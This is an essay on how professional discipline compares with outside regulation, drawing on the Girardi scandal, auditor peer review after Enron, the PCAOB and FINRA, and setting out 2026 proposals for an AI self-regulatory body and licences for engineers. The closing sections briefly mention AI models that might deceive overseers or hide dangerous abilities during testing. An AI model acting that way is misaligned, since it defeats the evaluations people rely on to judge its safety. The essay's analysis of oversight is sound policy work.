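US hospitals and medical boards still rely on doctors to judge other doctors. Lawyers and auditors once policed themselves in a similar way, but after public failures legislators gave much of that work to outsiders. The history of both professions lets us compare discipline by colleagues with discipline by outsiders.

### Thomas Girardi and the State Bar of California

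Thomas Girardi was one of the best-known lawyers in Los Angeles and won large settlements for injured people. Settlement money normally goes into the lawyer's client trust account, a bank account reserved for clients' money, and the lawyer then passes on the client's share. Many of Girardi's clients complained that their share never arrived.

They complained to the State Bar of California, the public body that licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers. It opened its first file on Girardi in August 1982 and eventually opened 205, about 120 of them over trust accounts. It imposed no public discipline until June 2022, when the California Supreme Court disbarred him. The State Bar of California's *Open Letter Regarding the State Bar’s Thomas V. Girardi Disclosure* (2022) gives the outcomes:

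| Outcome | Matters |
|---|---|
| Led to disbarment | 3 |
| Closed because Girardi was already disbarred | 64 |
| Closed with a private measure, such as a warning letter | 13 |
| Closed at intake | 60 |
| Closed after investigation | 61 |
| Closed just before the filing of charges | 4 |

The Bar received 69 of these complaints after 17 December 2020, once a petition to force Girardi's firm into bankruptcy made his troubles public. In the previous 38 years it had opened between three and four a year. In the early decades it usually closed cases for "insufficient evidence". The Bar must prove misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, which is difficult when a case depends on a client's word against a lawyer's. On one day in August 1992, it closed six matters with private measures, including two that involved alleged misappropriation.

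Girardi ended other complaints by paying the people who had made them. *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023), which the Bar commissioned from the law firm Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg, describes a pattern in which Girardi kept a client's money despite repeated requests and handed it over only after the client complained to the Bar. In return, the client dropped the complaint, and the Bar then closed the case, even where the evidence of a violation was clear. Lawyers whom Girardi owed a share of fees got their money in the same way.

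A complaint was therefore a good way to collect a debt, but it did little to deter theft. Suppose a lawyer withholds $100,000 from each of ten clients and three of them complain. He pays those three and keeps $700,000. To make the thefts unprofitable, the Bar would have to add a penalty of more than $233,000 for each complaint.

### What the Bar's inquiries found

In 2021, the lawyer Alyse Lazar reviewed 115 old Girardi files for the State Bar of California, which could not find another 15. She found staff errors in handling the cases but no sign of improper influence. Halpern May then looked beyond the files, collecting more than 950,000 documents and interviewing 74 people. According to the State Bar's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023), the first review cost about $25,000 and the second about $1.2 million.

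The second inquiry concluded that Girardi's connections had probably affected his cases. At least nine Bar employees or board members had ties to him or had accepted meals, travel or other benefits. While one investigator worked for the Bar, Girardi's firm paid him, his wife and their business more than $600,000. There was no evidence that this investigator decided any of Girardi's cases, but two other employees with conflicts of interest did.

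Staff with conflicts of interest closed eight of the 130 cases the Bar had opened by January 2021. The true number of such closures may be higher, because old records had disappeared and the investigators examined only selected files. But favouritism probably does not explain most of the closures. The Bar had no automated way to spot patterns of earlier complaints, so its staff could treat each complaint as a separate dispute about money.

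Some people were also reluctant to punish a prominent lawyer. In 2002, the Bar closed a trust account case that Lazar thought should have ended in suspension or disbarment. One witness recalled a Bar lawyer saying that Girardi was powerful, and had the impression that the Bar was afraid of him.

Appointing outside lawyers did not solve the problem. In 2010, a federal appeals court reprimanded Girardi after finding that he and other lawyers had misled it. Under California law, that ruling was conclusive evidence of misconduct. A lawyer from Girardi's own firm was then president of the Bar's board, so the chief prosecutor stepped aside and appointed an outside lawyer, who had very little experience with discipline cases. He imposed no discipline and later said he thought the court had "humiliated" the lawyers enough. Halpern May found that he had misapplied the law but did not find that Girardi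 had influenced him. In 2015, the Bar's acting executive director secretly wrote a memorandum recommending that another case be closed, and an outside lawyer submitted it as an independent recommendation.

Another law firm, Edelson, finally exposed Girardi in December 2020. Edelson had worked with him on lawsuits over the 2018 Lion Air crash, and it accused him of embezzling settlement money. A federal judge froze his assets. The Bar at first refused to release its records on him but gave way after the *Los Angeles Times* sued, as the California Assembly Judiciary Committee recounts. A jury convicted Girardi of wire fraud in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison in 2025.

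The Bar has since changed its rules. Staff can no longer close a case just because the client withdraws the complaint, and they must consider earlier complaints when a new one arrives. Lawyers have to report their client trust accounts every year. Lawyers used to elect some of the Bar's board members, but public officials now appoint them all, and more of the members are non-lawyers.

In 2023, California also began to require lawyers to report serious misconduct by other lawyers, the last state to do so. A 1988 Illinois case shows how this duty can stop private deals like those that protected Girardi. James Himmel had recovered money for a client whose previous lawyer had stolen from her, and the client agreed not to report that lawyer. The Illinois Supreme Court suspended Himmel for a year because he had not reported the lawyer either.

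The problem went beyond Girardi. The California State Auditor (2022) found that the Bar had failed to stop some lawyers from repeatedly breaking the rules. In one example, the Bar closed 87 complaints about a single lawyer over 20 years (ABA Journal, *California bar overlooks patterns of ethical wrongdoing, report says*).

### How often lawyers face discipline

The last national count covers 2019, when states disciplined 2,308 lawyers, about 0.2% of those in practice, according to the Federalist Society's *Profile of the Legal Profession*. Lawyers Mutual's *Check Out These ABA Stats on Lawyer Discipline Nationwide* puts the 2018 figure at 2,872, from 45 states and the District of Columbia. Both counts come from the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organisation. They include reprimands, so they cannot be compared with the rate of serious actions against doctors.

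According to an older survey, disciplinary agencies received 119,863 complaints in 2003. They dismissed more than 62,000 without a full investigation and another 45,000 after one. They publicly sanctioned 3,725 lawyers, or about three per 100 complaints, and privately sanctioned 2,495 (LawNext's *More than 6200 lawyers sanctioned* (2005)). Early dismissals are still common. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *After the Complaint* reports that an intake office in Massachusetts handled 3,773 complaints in 2025 and referred about 5% for formal investigation.

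Many of these dismissals are reasonable, because losing a case or disliking a lawyer's bill does not prove misconduct. But Girardi's record shows that serious complaints can be dismissed too, so a high dismissal rate does not show whether the complaints were baseless.

California's recent figures show no sign that the scandal led to more discipline. The State Bar of California's *State Bar Publishes 2024 Digital Annual Report* records 18,156 complaints and 186 disciplined lawyers. Its *State Bar Releases 2025 Digital Annual Report* records 21,205 complaints and 138 disciplined lawyers for 2025. Complaints rose by 17% while the number of disciplined lawyers fell by 26%. One year's change proves little, because cases often take more than a year and some complaints concern people who are not lawyers. Still, the 138 lawyers disciplined in 2025 were only about one in 2,000 of the state's 278,430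 licensed lawyers.

The agencies depend on complaints, mostly from clients. Those clients are typically individuals with personal matters such as divorce or immigration, the legal scholar Leslie Levin told Bloomberg Law. Nearly half of the 81 lawyers whom Illinois sanctioned in 2020 worked alone. A large company that distrusts its law firm can hire another or sue, and may not want the publicity of a complaint. The discipline figures are therefore weak evidence about conduct at big firms. Advocacy groups have recently begun to file complaints based on public information, which about 30 US jurisdictions allow (Bloomberg Law's *CONFERENCE REPORT* (2025)). These groups can report misconduct that occurs in open court, but they have no access to lawyers' trust accounts.

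### The Legal Services Act 2007

In England and Wales, the Law Society used to both represent solicitors, the lawyers who do most everyday legal work, and handle complaints against them. In a 2004 review, Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommended separating the two jobs. In 2006, a government-appointed commissioner fined the Law Society £250,000 for an inadequate plan to deal with complaints. Parliament separated the two jobs in the Legal Services Act 2007, which also covers barristers and other lawyers.

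For solicitors, the system now works as follows:

- The Law Society represents the profession.
- The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) writes the rules and investigates misconduct.
- An independent tribunal, which is older than the act, hears the most serious cases and can end a solicitor's career.
- The Legal Ombudsman deals with poor service and can order compensation.
- The Legal Services Board supervises the regulators and can fine them. Its chair and most of its members must not be lawyers.

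A client whose solicitor missed a deadline would go to the ombudsman, while one whose solicitor stole the proceeds of a house sale should also tell the SRA. The Law Society, which defends solicitors' interests, no longer decides whether to investigate them. The separation is incomplete, because the SRA is still legally a subsidiary of the Law Society and solicitors' fees pay for it.

There is little good evidence on whether solicitors behave better as a result. The act applied to the whole profession at once, so researchers have no obvious comparison group. A rise in sanctions could also mean either more misconduct or better detection. The ombudsman that handles complaints had a backlog of thousands of cases by 2021.

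The SRA's best-known failure, like Girardi's case, involved client accounts. When the law firm Axiom Ince collapsed in 2023, about £60 million of its clients' money was missing. A review for the Legal Services Board concluded in 2024 that the SRA had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently. It criticised the SRA's procedures but did not allege favouritism. Separation can remove a regulator's motive to protect a member, but it does not help the regulator detect missing money.

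The supervisor did at least commission and publish an outside review within about a year, while the California Bar took decades to examine its handling of Girardi. Solicitors also had to pay for the failure through their yearly contributions to the fund that compensates clients, which tripled to £90 each. This gives honest solicitors a reason to want stricter enforcement.

### Auditors who reviewed one another

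An auditor checks whether a company's accounts are reliable and reports the result to investors. The company pays the auditor, so an auditor who objects to the accounts risks losing a client.

From 1977, US accounting firms that audited listed companies belonged to a section of their professional association that required peer review. Every three years, accountants from another firm tested whether each firm followed its own quality control system. The Public Oversight Board (2002), a small body that depended on the profession for funding, supervised the process.

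Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron, which filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Accountancy Age's *Deloitte to review Enron audit* (2001) reports that Deloitte & Touche had just completed a peer review of Andersen and extended the review to Andersen's office in Houston, where Enron was based.

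Deloitte's favourable opinion on Andersen came out at the start of January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy, though some accounts date the review to August. Deloitte had reviewed 240 audits for the year to 31 August 2001 and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality control met professional standards (Los Angeles Times, *Arthur Andersen’s Audit Standards Pass Review*). Deloitte criticised Andersen's documentation and its communication with clients' audit committees, the directors who oversee the audit, but did not qualify its opinion (Accountancy Age, *Andersen audits slated by DTT*, 2002).

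Andersen's earlier record should also have worried a reviewer. In June 2001, it had paid a $7 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) over its audits of Waste Management, which had overstated its profits by more than $1 billion.

Like Deloitte, other large firms often reviewed their peers leniently. SEC staff had studied peer reviews among the five largest firms and found that the final assessments often ignored major mistakes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story relayed by CNN (2002). The large firms shared an interest in mild reports because each could expect a review from another, and investors suing a firm could use a harsh report against it.

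Fees help explain why Andersen's own controls failed. In 2000, the firm earned about $1 million a week from Enron for auditing and consulting (Accountancy Age, *Andersen braced for Enron probe*, 2001). That was well under 1% of its worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion. Andersen could easily have survived losing Enron's fees, but the partner in charge of the audit had much more to lose. Carl Bass belonged to the group that advised Andersen's auditors on difficult questions. When he objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron work.

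A criminal prosecution, not professional discipline, destroyed Andersen. The firm's staff had shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate, and federal prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice in March 2002. A jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. A criminal charge was a much stronger sanction than anything a peer reviewer could impose, but it came too late to help Enron's investors, and thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs.

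Government oversight had failed as well. The SEC had not fully reviewed any of Enron's annual reports after the one for 1997.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Public Oversight Board voted in January 2002 to dissolve itself. In July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, and only two may be accountants. Listed companies and brokers pay a compulsory fee to fund it, so audit firms cannot cut off its funding.

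A firm must register with the PCAOB to audit listed companies. The board inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least every three years. It can fine a firm or individual, or bar them from auditing listed companies. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems. In September 2026, it published such criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB (2026)). The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix the problems, but clients may choose an auditor without knowing about them.

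The act also addressed pressure from clients. The Congressional Research Service (2002) had asked whether consulting for Enron compromised Andersen's independence. Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. A company's audit committee, rather than the managers whose figures the auditor checks, now hires the auditor, though the company still pays the fee.

Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify their company's accounts and state that they are responsible for its internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. At larger companies, the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls. The White House accord also calls for AI companies to have internal controls and an external auditor, but it doesn't hold any executive responsible for a false assurance.

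### Whether inspections improved audits

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor gathered too little evidence to support its opinion. An audit of a retailer is deficient if nobody checked that the stock existed, even if every item was in the warehouse. The board chooses most audits because they look risky, so the rate does not apply to audits in general. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the combined rate rose and then fell:

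| Inspection year | Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the figures to 2024, along with a rate for all inspected firms of 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The 2025 figure comes from Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Deloitte and EY had a rate of 5% that year, but BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, had rates of 34% and 33%. Inspectors also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they examined (Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)).

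CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) doubts that the Big Four improved so much in a year. If the trend since 2022 had continued, their deficiency rate would have been 17%, not 8%, and the board offered no study to explain the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain it. The board inspected 64 PwC audits, and if it inspected as many at each of the other three firms, the difference is between about 44 deficient audits and about 20. Either the audits improved sharply, or the board chose easier ones or judged them more leniently. The poor results at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that inspectors were still finding faults.

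Research that does not rely on the board's own scores gives better evidence that inspections work. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of US-listed companies in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those in countries, including China, that refused them. He found no difference in quality between the two groups before inspections began. Afterwards, auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits.

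These are indirect measures of quality, and other differences between the countries that refused inspections and those that allowed them may have changed over the same years. But this comparison is much stronger than comparing audits from before and after 2002, when companies, investors and prosecutors all changed their behaviour. It suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors more careful.

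### Where the public board fell short

The PCAOB found many more bad audits than it punished. In 2019, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously deficient audits that the board's inspectors had found at the US Big Four since it began. Over the same period, the board had brought 18 enforcement cases against these firms or their staff, with fines totalling $6.5 million. Many deficient audits do not deserve a fine, but $6.5 million was far less than these firms' revenue for a single day. Regulators also have reason to hesitate before threatening one of only four firms that can audit the largest companies, especially after Andersen's collapse.

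The inspectors were not fully independent of the profession either. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and used them to get confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then improved some of the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case over this and over cheating on internal training exams. Inspectors need to understand auditing, and people who do can usually earn more at the firms they inspect.

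A public board also depends on politicians. The PCAOB survived an attempt to abolish it in 2025, but its chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the apparent request of the SEC's chairman. The board's budget then fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, according to Canadian Accountant. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 in 2024, and the penalties halved to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026)). In August 2026, it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026)). The PCAOB still registers, inspects and disciplines auditors, but the SEC can weaken it by changing its leaders and budget without an act of Congress.

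The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. He is basing this plan on quality control rules to which the SEC approved changes in November 2026 (Vien, in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*). A fault in the system can affect thousands of audits, so this may be a better use of a smaller staff. But the old peer reviews also concentrated on quality control, and Deloitte, reviewing Andersen, was satisfied with its system. Unlike peer reviewers, PCAOB inspectors don't work for a rival firm, but they would still need to open individual files to discover that a partner had given in to an important client.

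## Professional discipline for AI: engineer licences and a body modelled on FINRA

Nobody needs a licence to build an AI model. Doctors, lawyers and auditors can lose the right to practise, but an engineer fired from one AI developer for faking a safety test can start work at another the following week. Some reformers want to license the engineers. Others want to put the companies under an industry body that can expel them, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers.

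### A licence for AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that only licensed engineers build commercial AI products. Like doctors, they would have to meet entry requirements and follow a code of conduct. The profession would write technical standards for particular uses of AI and discipline its own members. An engineer whose work fell below those standards could also face a malpractice claim.

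Sharma wants the licence to give engineers grounds to refuse an employer's order. At present, if one engineer refuses to skip a safety test, the manager can give the job to a colleague. If everyone qualified to do the job risked losing their licence for skipping the test, the colleague would have the same reason to refuse.

In the earlier example, a developer gained $60 million by skipping ten weeks of testing, and the chance of being both detected and sanctioned was 15%. Suppose an engineer would earn a $100,000 bonus for complying with the order to skip the tests, and losing her licence would cost her $3 million in future pay. Her expected loss of $450,000 exceeds the bonus, so she refuses, even though the order would be profitable for the company. But if the company can dismiss her for refusing, and she would forfeit $2 million in shares, she is better off obeying.

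The licence would therefore need to protect engineers against dismissal. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations, and California's general whistleblower law protects employees who refuse to take part in breaking the law. Neither clearly protects an engineer who refuses an order that is dangerous but legal. A professional code with legal force could provide that protection.

### Teams, standards and executives

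US experience with engineering licences is not very encouraging. States license the engineers who design buildings and bridges, but most exempt those who work on a manufacturer's own products, and only about a fifth of US engineers hold a licence. In 2013, the national council of licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers. Only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the council discontinued it in 2019. The low uptake suggests that engineers will not seek a licence unprompted, but it does not show that a compulsory one would fail, because few employers required this one.

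Large teams make it hard to decide whom to discipline. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the people who chose its training data, those who built its classifiers and those who tested it may all share the fault. The construction industry deals with this by making one engineer answer for the whole design. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. A late change to the design had doubled the load on a connection, and nobody had calculated whether it would hold. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings, although Gillum had left the details to others.

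An AI developer could similarly have one licensed engineer sign each risk assessment. But while Gillum's firm could have calculated the load on the connection, nobody has a comparable way to calculate whether a model will deceive its overseers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top scores on tests, results come without error margins, and a certificate may no longer describe a system that changes the day after it is issued.

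Malpractice law could make weak standards a bigger problem. Courts largely let doctors set their own standard of care. If courts deferred to AI engineers in the same way, an engineer who ran the customary tests would escape liability, however poor those tests were. Under ordinary negligence law, by contrast, a court can find a whole industry careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

Executives also make the most important decisions. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against flying in the cold. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then recommended the launch, and seven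 astronauts died.

A licence would have helped only if the launch had needed a licensed engineer's approval and Lund had feared losing his licence more than losing his job. Even then, a company can choose which engineer to ask, and one who refuses to sign a release may not get to review the next, much as an auditor who objects to a client's accounts may lose the client. Licensing can strengthen an engineer's position inside a company without disciplining the company.

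### How FINRA gets its power

A brokerage firm that deals with the public generally cannot operate without joining FINRA, a private nonprofit. More than 3,000 firms belong to it, and their individual brokers must also register. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion closes a firm's brokerage business and a permanent bar ends a broker's career (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

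FINRA's staff examine firms' records and investigate suspected violations, such as a broker trading a pensioner's savings dozens of times in a year to earn commissions. FINRA can fine the broker, order repayment, or suspend or bar him. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Fees from the industry pay for FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

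The SEC also supervises FINRA's rules. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. A brokerage therefore cannot delete a rule it is about to break, as an AI developer can with its own framework.

Courts have given FINRA absolute immunity from private damages claims over its regulatory acts. In *Sparta Surgical v. NASD* (1998), a company sued FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, for suspending trading in its shares on the day of a public offering. A federal appeals court held that the NASD was immune even if it had acted capriciously and badly harmed the company. Hospital reviewers, by contrast, keep their immunity only if they act reasonably.

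The immunity covers regulation, not business activities such as advertising. In *Weissman v. NASD* (2007), another appeals court let an investor who had lost money on WorldCom shares sue over advertisements in which Nasdaq, then part of the NASD, had promoted the company. The immunity also does not protect brokers, whose customers can still bring claims against them, usually in arbitration that FINRA runs.

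Immunity lets FINRA expel a wealthy firm without risking a ruinous lawsuit. But an investor who loses her savings because FINRA ignored warnings about a broker cannot sue FINRA, so she has to rely on the SEC or Congress to correct FINRA. An AI body with the same immunity could approve a dangerous model without being liable to the people it harmed, though they could still sue the developer unless Congress protected the developer too.

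### What happens to brokers with misconduct records

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru tested how well this system removes bad advisers. They used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. Their measure of misconduct included customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award, regulatory sanctions, and dismissals after an allegation.

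About 7% of advisers had a misconduct record, and at some large firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Employers did react: 48% of advisers left their firm after misconduct, compared with 19% of other advisers in a typical year. But 44% of those who left after misconduct had a new job in the industry within a year. For every 100 advisers, the figures imply:

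| One year later | After misconduct | Without misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Still at the same firm | 52 | 81 |
| At another firm in the industry | 21 | 10 |
| Out of the industry | 27 | 9 |

Almost three quarters of the advisers with new misconduct were therefore still in the business a year later. Firms that hired advisers dismissed by other firms for misconduct tended to employ more people with misconduct records.

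The high rate of repeat misconduct suggests that advisers' records contain useful warnings, and unlike hospitals' reports on doctors, these records are public. FINRA had solved much of the detection problem, yet for many advisers the only consequence was a change of employer. The figures do not show that FINRA should have barred all of these advisers, because a firm may settle a weak complaint when a hearing would cost more, and one mistake does not always justify ending a career.

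FINRA later gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct. But Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has also called FINRA's fines too low, saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

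The SEC can overturn FINRA's decisions but has too few staff to review every case that FINRA drops, so public supervision did not make FINRA strict. A register of AI engineers would probably be similarly weak if it recorded misconduct but left hiring to the companies, because a developer that badly needs a skilled engineer has a strong reason to overlook an old sanction.

### The 2026 proposals

In April 2026, Thomas proposed a body for AI modelled on FINRA. Congress would require every developer above a certain size to join a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes rules and disciplines its members. A new federal agency would oversee it. He would build the organisation from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members included every major US developer except xAI. If a model scored above a threshold on the Forum's test for biological risk, its developer would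 have to run further tests before release. If the developer released the model without running them, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the developer. The agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June and called the proposed body a "FARO". On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version. His standards body would decide which models count as frontier models, and design and run the tests. It would work with government laboratories on national security. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Once the tests had been shown to work, testing would become compulsory for any model sold in the United States.

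Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator and that the White House was reviewing it. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of the story, describes a body that would vet models for safety with industry input and report to the SEC.

| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who pays | Sanctions |
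|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Industry body, with a federal agency's approval | Developers | Fines, suspension of a model, a ban on operating |
| Google, June | Industry body under federal supervision | Industry, on the FINRA model | No detailed scheme |
| Hassabis, July | Standards body with independent experts on its board | Leading developers | None at first; later, no US release without testing |
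| Treasury-backed plan, July | Independent body with industry input, under the SEC | The companies it oversees | None reported |

Thomas (2026) observes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that most of the plans do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules, so the last column has little in it. Under his own, more specific design from July, the body's staff would audit developers' work from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, including work on models used only inside the company. The body would impose lighter sanctions itself, such as extra tests, and leave large fines and suspensions after release mostly to the supervisor.

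Thomas also proposed a more modest use of individual licences. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the body to sign off on evaluations. They would sit on a committee with officers from other companies and could take warnings directly to the body's board. This is more practical than licensing every AI engineer because it applies to a small group with a defined task. A safety officer who lost the licence could not do the same job for a competitor, so the kind of rehiring that Egan and his colleagues found would be harder.

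The voluntary stage is the weakest part of Hassabis's plan. Kahn says that developers would submit models at least 30 days before release, while Nguyen and colleagues say up to 30 days. If 30 days is the maximum, a developer could presumably submit its model the day before launch. Waiting a full month could be expensive. At its reported rate, OpenAI takes in about $3.3 billion in 30 days, so a delay that cost it 1% of that would cost $33 million, and under a voluntary scheme it would face no fine for releasing the model sooner. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the safety nonprofit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but asked for a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

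The comparison with FINRA is also imperfect. FINRA mostly polices how brokers behave. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* points out that FINRA has little role in vetting financial products before they go on sale. A body that tested models before release would be closer to the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. FINRA's record is therefore useful evidence about discipline, but not about whether an industry body can judge a dangerous product in 30 days.

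### Where the plans stood in December 2026

The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation and circulated it internally, but the draft stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Officials briefed Trump, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic on the FINRA-style plan in mid-August. Mark Zuckerberg then told Trump in a phone call that he opposed the idea. One person briefed on the call said Zuckerberg urged Trump to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach, but did not ask him to drop the plan.

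By early September, the White House was considering two options, which *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a FINRA-style body and a voluntary scheme like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. At the end of the month, Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord, which created neither.

In early December 2026, no AI body modelled on FINRA existed. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed it among floated ideas on 2 December. The White House had neither adopted the plan nor publicly ruled it out. Several bipartisan bills would require audits and evaluations before release, but none had become law (Tam, *United States*).

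Thomas had called a self-regulatory organisation the most politically viable route to regulation, because safety advocates would get binding rules and companies would help write them. The idea met resistance from both groups. Zuckerberg thought it was too much regulation. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in asking Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

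Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may help the second group. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was adding duties to the FRONTIER Act, including disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trump can still veto such a bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

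### A regulator with a dozen members

An AI body might have about a dozen members, far fewer than FINRA. FINRA's members pay an average of about $430,000 each, so it can risk offending most of them. If 12 developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, each would provide more than 8% of its budget. Any developer could also plausibly warn that strict enforcement would help China.

Thomas replies that a small membership is easier to watch. Bernard Madoff's fraud went undetected for years among thousands of brokerages, whereas the companies that build frontier models are well known. He also expects developers to want their rivals scrutinised, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. But the large accounting firms were rivals too, and they reviewed one another leniently because each could expect a review in return.

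The history of FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, shows that an industry body can overlook conduct that profits many of its members. In 1994, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police its market properly, and the NASD gave more board seats to people from outside the industry. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because they had data on the dealers' quotes. Outside researchers would have no comparable data on how an AI body judged unreleased models, so a lenient examiner would be harder to catch.

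Thomas's July design tries to prevent industry capture through the makeup of the board and the source of the body's funding. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. (FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.) A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the body, so no developer could threaten to withhold its share. Paying 200 engineers $1 million each, Thomas's benchmark, would cost $200 million a year, which is less than two days of OpenAI's revenue.

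The rule for choosing independent governors is less convincing. So that the industry respects them, Thomas would require each candidate to win a majority of both the industry governors and the independent ones. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, three industry governors could block any candidate they considered too strict. The independent governors could block lenient candidates in the same way, but an empty seat would suit companies that want fewer rules. Letting the supervisor fill a seat after a deadlock would be safer.

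Nguyen and colleagues doubt that changing who sits on a board can solve the problem, since even public members may drift towards the industry's view. They compare developers that pay for their own evaluation with the companies that paid for credit ratings on their own bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let developers fund shared testing tools, but the money for defining what counts as safe should come from neutral sources. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations, and developers would have to commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

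This division is sensible because writing a test requires more inside knowledge than setting the pass mark. Developers' staff know best how a model might hide a dangerous ability, so a body that excluded them would probably write worse tests. Setting the pass mark means deciding how much danger is acceptable, and that decision costs developers the most money.

Thomas would also let the supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body's answer was inadequate. This would work only if the supervisor had the expertise to write the rule. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks or judging developers' safeguards, according to a paper abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Thomas would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards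 and Innovation, the government's main AI testing group. The center's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

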